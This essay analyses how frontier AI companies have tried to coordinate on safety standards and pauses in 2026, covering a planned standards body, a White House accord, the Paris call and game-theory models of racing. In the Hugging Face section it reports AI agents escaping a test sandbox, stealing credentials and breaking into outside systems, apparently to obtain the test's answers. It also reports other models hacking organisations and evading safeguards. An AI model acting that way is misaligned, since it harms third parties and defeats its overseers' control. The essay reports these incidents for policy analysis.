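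The three companies went ahead without the government. Hindustan Times reported that the talks OpenAI confirmed on 15 September had been going on since Hassabis published his proposal in July. Amodei's 12 September essay calling for a slowdown therefore did not start them. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also puts the start of the talks before the essay.

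Chris Lehane of OpenAI had written earlier in September that his company would help build a voluntary scheme "with or without government support". He added that industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them.

By 24 September the planned body had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would have four main jobs, according to Asianet Newsable:

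- **Testing.** It would support outside organisations that test models before release.
- **Incidents.** It would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents.
- **Existing promises.** It would define how the companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice.
- **Auditors.** It would set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and companies.

SAFA's third job would address the weakness in the Seoul commitments. If SAFA defined what counts as keeping a promise, companies could no longer each interpret it to suit themselves. The first two jobs overlap heavily with what the Frontier Model Forum set out to do in 2023. According to 李, the difference is that SAFA is meant to be stronger, since its planners want it to be able to carry out its decisions and take a direct part in testing.

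They had not agreed on how strong it should be, though. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models, but several members of the group thought it lacked the resources to test them thoroughly. CAISI also lacked stable leadership. Kahn reported that its director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after about three months. The group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

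Stan notes that the planners have not publicly set out any enforcement powers. SAFA would borrow FINRA's structure without the law that makes brokers join. A company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave, and its rivals could do little except publicise its departure. That publicity might still matter to a company that sells to banks or governments if those customers came to expect SAFA's approval, but none of the planners seems to have said that customers would.

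Membership was also unsettled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies leading the plan, and Microsoft, which had founded the Forum with them, was not named as a partner. 李 reports that the planners did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models (models that anyone can download and modify). SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough, but SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to judge that. A company that stayed out could become subject to rules it had no part in writing, though it would more likely ignore them.

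The group considered people from both parties to lead it. Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden, were candidates for chief executive. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached both. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on the shortlist for chair.

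Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the companies. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Beth Barnes runs METR, one of the four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. If she took the post, she would advise the body that decides who is qualified to do METR's work. Either could still be a good choice, since few other people know as much about testing frontier models. But Hassabis's board, which would have an independent majority, would need a workable definition of independence.

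According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the exercise and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation. SAFA could answer this criticism by launching with a published standard and a member willing to be judged by it. None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December, so SAFA remains under negotiation.

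### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after news of SAFA broke, six companies signed an accord with Trump. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The signatories included Meta and Nvidia but not Microsoft or Amazon, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

The deadlines set on 3 December belong to four commitments, as the White House described them in a statement reported by CNA:

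- **Internal controls.** By 31 December 2026 each company announces how it will monitor its models' alignment and keep them from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for these controls follow by 31 January 2027.
- **An internal team.** Each company forms one by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models.
- **An external auditor.** Each company hires one by the same date.
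- **A board review.** Each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review whether it is complying.

Each company carries out these duties internally, without having to show the others anything, and a committee of its own directors checks compliance. The requirement to prevent unexpected access at least addresses the right problem, since OpenAI's agents gained such access to Hugging Face in July.

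This design probably explains why companies that opposed a common regulator joined the Accord. Zuckerberg has argued that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat, and the Accord's signatories agree to little more than that. Because the Accord left out the common standard, it achieved the consensus that the White House had wanted in August.

Companies must choose their auditors by the end of December, but SAFA, which was meant to set the qualifications for auditors, may not exist until 2027. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who look for different things. If SAFA launches, it could still standardize the audits later, using the auditors' first reports as a starting point.

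### The Paris call

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris call of November 2026. The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada, and OpenAI and Anthropic of the United States, according to BetaKit. Among other things, the signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities and limitations of their frontier models, monitor the models closely, and develop and follow common technical standards.

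The last of these promises goes further than the Accord, which leaves standards to each company. However, the Paris call does not appear to assign any particular body to write common standards. SAFA might be a candidate, as two of its three planners have signed the call. But Google, Hassabis's employer, has not signed, so it would be helping to write standards that it had not promised to follow.

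In September, Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Two months later, Cohere and two of those companies signed the declaration promising common standards. His complaint had been about who writes the rules, so the company may have been more comfortable with a declaration backed by governments and smaller developers.

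Neither the US nor the Chinese government has signed, which limits what the six governments can do, since most frontier developers are based in those two countries. France or Canada could in principle restrict a model in its own market, but nothing announced so far commits them to doing that.

### The bodies and agreements compared

| Body or agreement | Intended powers | Members or backers | Notable absentees or opponents | Outcome by early December 2026 |
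|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind safety council (2015) | Advice to one company | DeepMind, Google executives, Musk and other outsiders | Other AI companies | Lapsed, with no known output |
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Guidance that members may ignore | Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft, and many non-profits and universities | Baidu, which joined in 2018 and left in 2020 | Still active, but thin |
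| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Shared research, good practice and information sharing | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | SpaceX and all Chinese developers | Still active, with a fund and a voluntary sharing agreement but no binding standards |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None. Each company sets and applies its own thresholds | 16 companies at first, including xAI and Zhipu AI | Most Chinese developers, including DeepSeek | Agreed, but with no common threshold or outside check |
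| Hassabis's body and the draft White House order (July–August 2026) | Under Hassabis's plan, voluntary testing, then power to keep models off the US market | Praise from Altman, Musk and Nadella. Support from Bessent | Meta and Nvidia opposed the order | Stalled before Trump signed anything |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors. Own testing and enforcement undecided | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta and many open-source developers, at least at first | Under negotiation |
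| White House Accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, a safety team, an external auditor and a board review at each company | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers | Signed, with the first deadlines on 31 December |
| Paris call (November 2026) | Disclosure, some independent testing, early warnings, shutdowns and common standards | Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere | Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments | Signed, with no clear means of enforcement |

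## Agreements to slow down or pause together

Common standards limit a company's freedom somewhat, but slowing down gives its rivals time to overtake it. Companies have therefore made few promises to slow down, and have attached conditions to most of them.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made the earliest of these promises in its charter of April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The company made the promise because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would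 become a race with no time for safety precautions.

OpenAI asked for nothing in return, which makes this promise more generous than anything its rivals have offered since. However, OpenAI alone decides whether the promise applies, and it would have to conclude that the rival was careful, shared its values and would probably build AGI first. If OpenAI believes it is ahead, it never has to reach the last of those conclusions. The charter also doesn't specify what help OpenAI would give, which could range from advice to the use of its computers.

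OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause. It came closest to combining with a safety-focused rival in November 2023, in the days after its board dismissed Altman. Reuters reported that the board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined both. Ilya Sutskever, then a board member, testified in 2025 that he did not know which side had made the first approach, and he recalled that the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

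Neither account suggests that the directors were acting on the charter. They needed a new chief executive, and OpenAI was not behind its competitors, since GPT-4 was widely thought to be the best model available. The episode was therefore not a test of the clause, though it is evidence that some directors would consider a merger in a crisis.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit its charter's promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that the company will no longer do so. That may be right, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) neither mentions nor withdraws the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in late June. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than the charter's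 promise, because he doesn't say what would trigger this cooperation and OpenAI would keep competing. He also promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but he does not explain why the promise to step aside was left out.

### The 2023 letter and a pause based on tests

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly.

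Tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter asking AI labs to pause, including Musk, who founded xAI the same year. No company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter, not agreeing to its request.

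*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which OpenAI published two months after the letter, suggested that the leading developers could instead agree to cap how much AI capability grows each year, with a new international body to back the agreement. This is close to what the industry now calls pacing. OpenAI proposed no figure for the cap and did not offer to follow one on its own.

A six-month pause has a fixed length, whatever the models can do. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, which they published later in 2023, tied the pause to test results instead. Their scheme has five steps:

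1. **Test.** Developers or outside assessors run safety evaluations on frontier models to look for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Fail and pause.** Each time a model fails, its developer stops further work on it.
3. **Notify.** The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models.
4. **Investigate.** Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. **Resume.** Developers restart the work only after meeting set safety thresholds.

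Suppose one company's new model turns out to be able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. That company would stop developing the model, and rivals training models of similar ability would stop too. None of them would resume until someone found a way to remove or block the capability and new tests confirmed that the fix worked.

The scheme has four versions, one each based on public pressure, a pausing agreement, a shared auditor and law. Under a pausing agreement, the developers promise one another to pause under certain conditions. A shared auditor has a separate contract with each developer, tests everyone's models and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers the public-pressure version the safest legally but expects it to achieve little, while the two contractual versions carry more risk under antitrust law.

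The scheme also requires someone to decide which models are "similar", and a rival that had just spent heavily on a training run would want a narrow definition. A company that failed a test would have to halt its own work and would annoy every competitor, so a developer that runs its own tests might choose easy ones. The shared auditor deals with this problem better than the pausing agreement does, because developers no longer grade themselves. No group of companies appears to have adopted any of the four versions.

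### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would never train a model without adequate safety guarantees in advance, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the website Frontier Voices. Chris Painter of the independent evaluator METR called the change a shift into "triage mode" and warned that the danger could now rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

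In June Anthropic offered a conditional promise instead. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, it wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

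Anthropic did not act alone, reasoning that a unilateral pause would mainly change which company was in front. It also warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticized the June offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse. This fairly describes the risk, and Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer. But rivals could have tested whether Anthropic meant it by proposing a pause that met its conditions, and none is known to have done so.

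### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack made the question more urgent. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in a closed environment. The models broke out, used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the open internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

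METR investigated the attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to early accounts, they were after the answers. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, which it said it had never meant to release. Altman said the breach had also forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's safety policy already required it to pause development if a model reached the policy's highest risk tier. Several outside experts told Fortune that the attack might have met that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July.

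Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, other developers would have stopped comparable work after the news. Instead, similar cases came out one at a time, as listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. Google did so only on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, although its model had broken into three companies in May.

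Google's case therefore happened about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear when Google noticed, but if it had known and told its rivals at once, OpenAI might have secured its test environment in time. The third step of the scheme would have been useful even without a pause.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading companies published their letter on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The number of signatures kept rising, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a copy with 1,224.

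The signatories asked for help in building tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier, not for any one company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Some wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming growth in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and argued that developers had to coordinate to slow down.

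The letter is good evidence that many people inside rival companies see the same problem. But they signed as individuals, so it does not commit any company to anything, even though one signatory runs one. Signing it was also easier than agreeing to a pause would have been, because the tools do not exist yet and nobody has to give anything up until they do.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published a more detailed plan on 12 September. He had two reasons for wanting to slow down. One was the Hugging Face attack, and the other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on alignment. His three steps are:

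1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
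3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The first step makes the second possible, because a company is unlikely to hold back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing so. The first step is also the only one a company can take alone, and Anthropic committed to it that day. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported giving evaluators access. For the third step, the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, though it does not limit what either country builds.

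The companies continued to release new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and two more models on 9 November. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so these releases were consistent with his word, but they make the slowdown hard to see from outside. OpenAI's caution was more visible. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and it then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

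### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down without waiting for its rivals. The company is delaying pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

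Anthropic is moving dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees will follow, according to UA.News. It has also begun training sensitive models on isolated computers, where they are harder to steal. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei accepts that it will make up for some of the lost time.

He calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long does seem substantial for a company's position in the race, but less so for the speed of the field. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even a company that made no progress for six weeks would improve its models much more over the year than it had the year before.

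*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October. The filing gives Anthropic some support, because a false statement there could have led to legal trouble. But it also means that the company had decided on the delay at least a month before the essay that presented the delay to the public. The embedded evaluators could in principle confirm the dates, which would answer most of the objection.

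Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days when a new model is much more powerful than the last.

His proposed law would also make companies assess risks before training a model and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and a regulator could block training or deployment if a model reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

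OpenAI replied within hours with a plan for companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing.

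OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity is calculated from the probability the model gave to each successive piece of a test text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. The result depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so it is hard to compare models from different companies.

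Pachocki admits this weakness. He also concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A limit would be a minimum perplexity, since lower perplexity means a stronger model. A company could stay above that minimum while its models became much more useful, and more dangerous, by other means. OpenAI therefore proposes that developers also use other evaluations, but it has not said which ones or how much they would count.

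OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures over time, though it considers them commercially sensitive. Outsiders cannot verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI has still not set the first limit, or said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei nevertheless welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

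Both companies now want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing set levels of capability. They differ mainly on who should enforce this. Amodei wants Congress to act, while OpenAI assigns governments no particular role. That is a change for OpenAI, whose leaders called earlier in 2026 for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

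### What companies did alone and what they agreed

| Kind of restraint | What companies have done alone | What they have agreed together |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Anthropic and OpenAI each work with independent evaluators | Under the White House Accord, each of six companies hires its own auditor |
| Pausing or delaying training | OpenAI paused in July and September. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November | Nothing |
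| Slowing AI that builds its own successor | Anthropic waits 14 days | Nothing |
| Capability limits | OpenAI has proposed thresholds but set none | Nothing |
| A common measure of capability | OpenAI has promised to publish perplexity figures | Nothing |
| Stopping when a model is too dangerous | Companies set their own thresholds and judge their own models | General promises in the Seoul commitments and the Paris call |

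OpenAI complained in its November statement that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. It had paused in September "at a real competitive cost", and no other company had promised to match the pause. Business Standard notes that Anthropic's 14-day wait is also a company experiment, not an industry rule.

No joint agreement to slow down or pause appears to exist. Four consumers allege that one does, and they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI arm over it in September. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. These include Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Such remarks are evidence that the executives want to coordinate,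 but they do not commit any company to stop specific work for a set period. The plaintiffs would probably have cited a contract containing such a commitment if they had known of one.

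## The view that rivalry makes refusal rational

The simplest explanation for this record is that each company expects to do better by carrying on, whatever its rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and ask why two people who want the same thing can't do it.

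### The two-company game

The standard answer comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to hold back for safety (cooperate) or continue at full speed (defect). The table shows how well each does, in arbitrary units, with A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
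| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing ahead. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which sets out a similar table to dispute it, cautions that the exact numbers matter much less than their order.

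The companies in this game don't have to be greedy. Felstead points out that each company might believe it is more careful than its competitors, and therefore conclude that it should keep going. A company that wants AI to be safe could then rank the outcomes in the same order as one that only wants market share, because it thinks the worst result is a less careful rival in the lead.

Free-riding becomes easier with more companies. Suppose a new safety test costs $10 million to develop and would save each of six companies $4 million. The test is worth $24 million to the group, but no company would pay for it alone. If they agree to split the bill, each is tempted to use the test without paying its share. Similarly, if five developers slow down, a sixth that doesn't still benefits from some of the reduction in risk and gains ground on the others.

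### Repeated play and verification

Companies deal with each other for years, so one that breaks a promise can expect its rivals to respond. Suppose companies A and B promise to cooperate, and each will defect forever once it discovers that the other has cheated. Cheating takes k periods to discover. Let δ (delta) be the weight a company puts on a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff in this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

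Call the four payoffs T for defecting alone (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating alone (0). A company that keeps its promise gets R in every period, which is worth:

R / (1 − δ)

A company that cheats gets T for k periods and P in every period after that:

[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k] / (1 − δ)

Keeping the promise pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition:

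δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The longer a defection goes unnoticed, the more a company has to care about the future for cooperation to be worthwhile.

| Periods before discovery (k) | Smallest δ at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

For a company whose δ is 0.7, keeping its promise is worth 10. Cheating is worth about 7.3 if the rival notices after one period, and about 13.5 if the rival takes four, because the company has longer to profit before anyone responds.

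Verification therefore matters, because an inspector who spots cheating quickly makes it less profitable and protects the company that kept its word, which would otherwise get nothing in every period before it found out. Four periods is not an extreme assumption if a period is a month. Google's model broke into three companies in May 2026, and the public learned of it in September. That was an accident rather than a broken promise, but a company could probably hide a forbidden training run for at least as long.

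Taken literally, though, the formula is encouraging. A company that values next year's profits at 90% of this year's could rationally cooperate even if cheating went unnoticed for six years. For refusal to be rational in repeated play, something has to weaken the threat of later punishment. The race might end, for example. If there is a 10% chance each month that one company wins for good, leaving no later round in which to punish a cheat, the tolerable delay in detection falls from six years to six months. A lead gained by cheating might also last after the rival finds out, whereas in this game the cheat's payoff immediately drops to 1.

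Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because a company that expects the other to race still does best by racing.

### Trust and the five factors

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) is the standard account of how companies might escape this trap. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. In their model, whether a company should cooperate depends on how likely its rival is to do the same. If the rival cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth pR + (1 − p)S and defecting is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Five factors make cooperation more attractive.

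| Factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A company is more confident that its rival will cooperate | Evidence that the rival has kept earlier promises |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | A company that slows down keeps its customers |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains less | A regulator fines companies that neglect safety |
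| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | An accident damages the whole industry |

In a single round with the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 4p + 1, so defecting is better even if the company is certain that its rival will cooperate. Trust is therefore not enough to make cooperation rational, and at least one of the payoffs has to change as well.

Other industries have changed the incentives to neglect safety. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason these companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. Askell and colleagues expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

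The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, but in some markets latecomers do better because they can free-ride on the leader's research. On this view, companies would also find it easier to cooperate over many rounds than in one, unless AI progress became so rapid that the race was more like a single round.

Askell and colleagues list the ways their analysis simplifies reality. Real companies can cooperate to different degrees, and may break an agreement without meaning to or disagree about what it required. This makes the threat of permanent defection less attractive, because a single misunderstanding would end cooperation for good. They note that some forgiveness can prevent this.

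### When knowing more about rivals is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that the danger can increase when companies know more about each other, so even if verification helps, it doesn't follow that they should share as much information as possible.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

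A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The teams also feel some degree of "enmity", e, which makes a rival's success worth 1 − e to them. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own skill. In the third, each team knows every team's skill. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

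| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own skill | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety, because that is its only chance of winning. When everyone's skill is public, the danger comes from close races, where the leader has to give up safety to stay ahead of a rival just behind it. At full enmity, the leader's safety equals its lead in skill, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knows neither its own skill nor its rivals' can't adjust its risks in this way.

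Public knowledge of the teams' skill is usually more dangerous than private knowledge, but it can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. Complete ignorance is always safest. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but can reduce it if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot.

The result is compatible with the case for verification, because the two concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close their rivals are in a one-time race where no one can make agreements. A verifier would tell a company whether its rival had kept a promise. But checking an agreement to limit capability requires measuring capability, and in this model, publishing measurements such as OpenAI's perplexity figures could encourage a rival that learns it is close behind to take more risks. An outside assessor could avoid this by reporting only whether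 each company had stayed within the limit.

### When an accident would hurt everyone

The basic game leaves out accidents. Suppose that if either company races, the risk of an accident lowers each company's expected payoff by 3 units, and that the risk is no greater if both race. Payoffs then fall by 3 in every outcome except mutual cooperation, which changes the game.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
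|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A defects | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each company now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races, so the outcome can depend on trust. A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion with a model in which two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. If the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from advancing, a firm keeps advancing whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it wants to stop as long as its rival does too. Both then stop if each can see at once that the other has stopped, but if they find out only after a delay, they may both keep going until disaster strikes.

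Greater transparency can also do harm in their model. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival stop first, because it gets a little further ahead by waiting. This is free-riding again. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, though even faster monitoring restores it.

The prospect of a worse accident would not necessarily stop the companies from racing. If each company lost 300 units in an accident instead of 3, A would still race when it expected B to, because −299 is better than −300. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues similarly that if the winner of a race to AGI gains a large enough advantage, the fear of coming second leads companies to race however bad the shared catastrophe would be.

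This argument depends on one racer being as dangerous as two. If A loses 3 units when only B races but more than 4 when both race, A does better by holding back even when B races. *Against racing to AGI* also disputes the payoffs, arguing that people overestimate what they would gain by winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

The losses may not be equal either. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects every firm equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race in which the risk falls on the developers that ignore safety. The losses from the attack on Hugging Face fell somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI had to stop its own training for a while, but its rivals also faced questions about whether their models had carried out similar attacks.

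A second model is closer to the choice companies face now, because its firms can change speed at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. At low risk, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. At intermediate risk, either racing or a joint slowdown can be stable, depending on what each firm expects. At high risk, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

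In one example from the intermediate range, a leader slows down to let safety research keep up, but its rival keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A firm that abandons a mutually beneficial slowdown therefore avoids only a small loss.

The model also accounts for a lasting lead, which the simple game leaves out. A firm can develop an AI model in secret and keep much of its advantage after its rival finds out. At intermediate risk, firms can sustain pacing only if these secret periods are short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten them by reporting on AI models before release. Faster safety research also helps, because firms then give up less by pacing.

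These are theoretical models, and nobody has measured the risk or the rewards of winning well enough to say which case describes the AI industry.

### Evidence of competitive pressure

Companies talk as if restraint hurts them competitively. OpenAI complained that it had paused in September without knowing other labs' standards, and that the pause had weakened its competitive position. It was describing the situation of a player who has to choose before seeing the other's move. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has also acknowledged that delays can put a company at a disadvantage.

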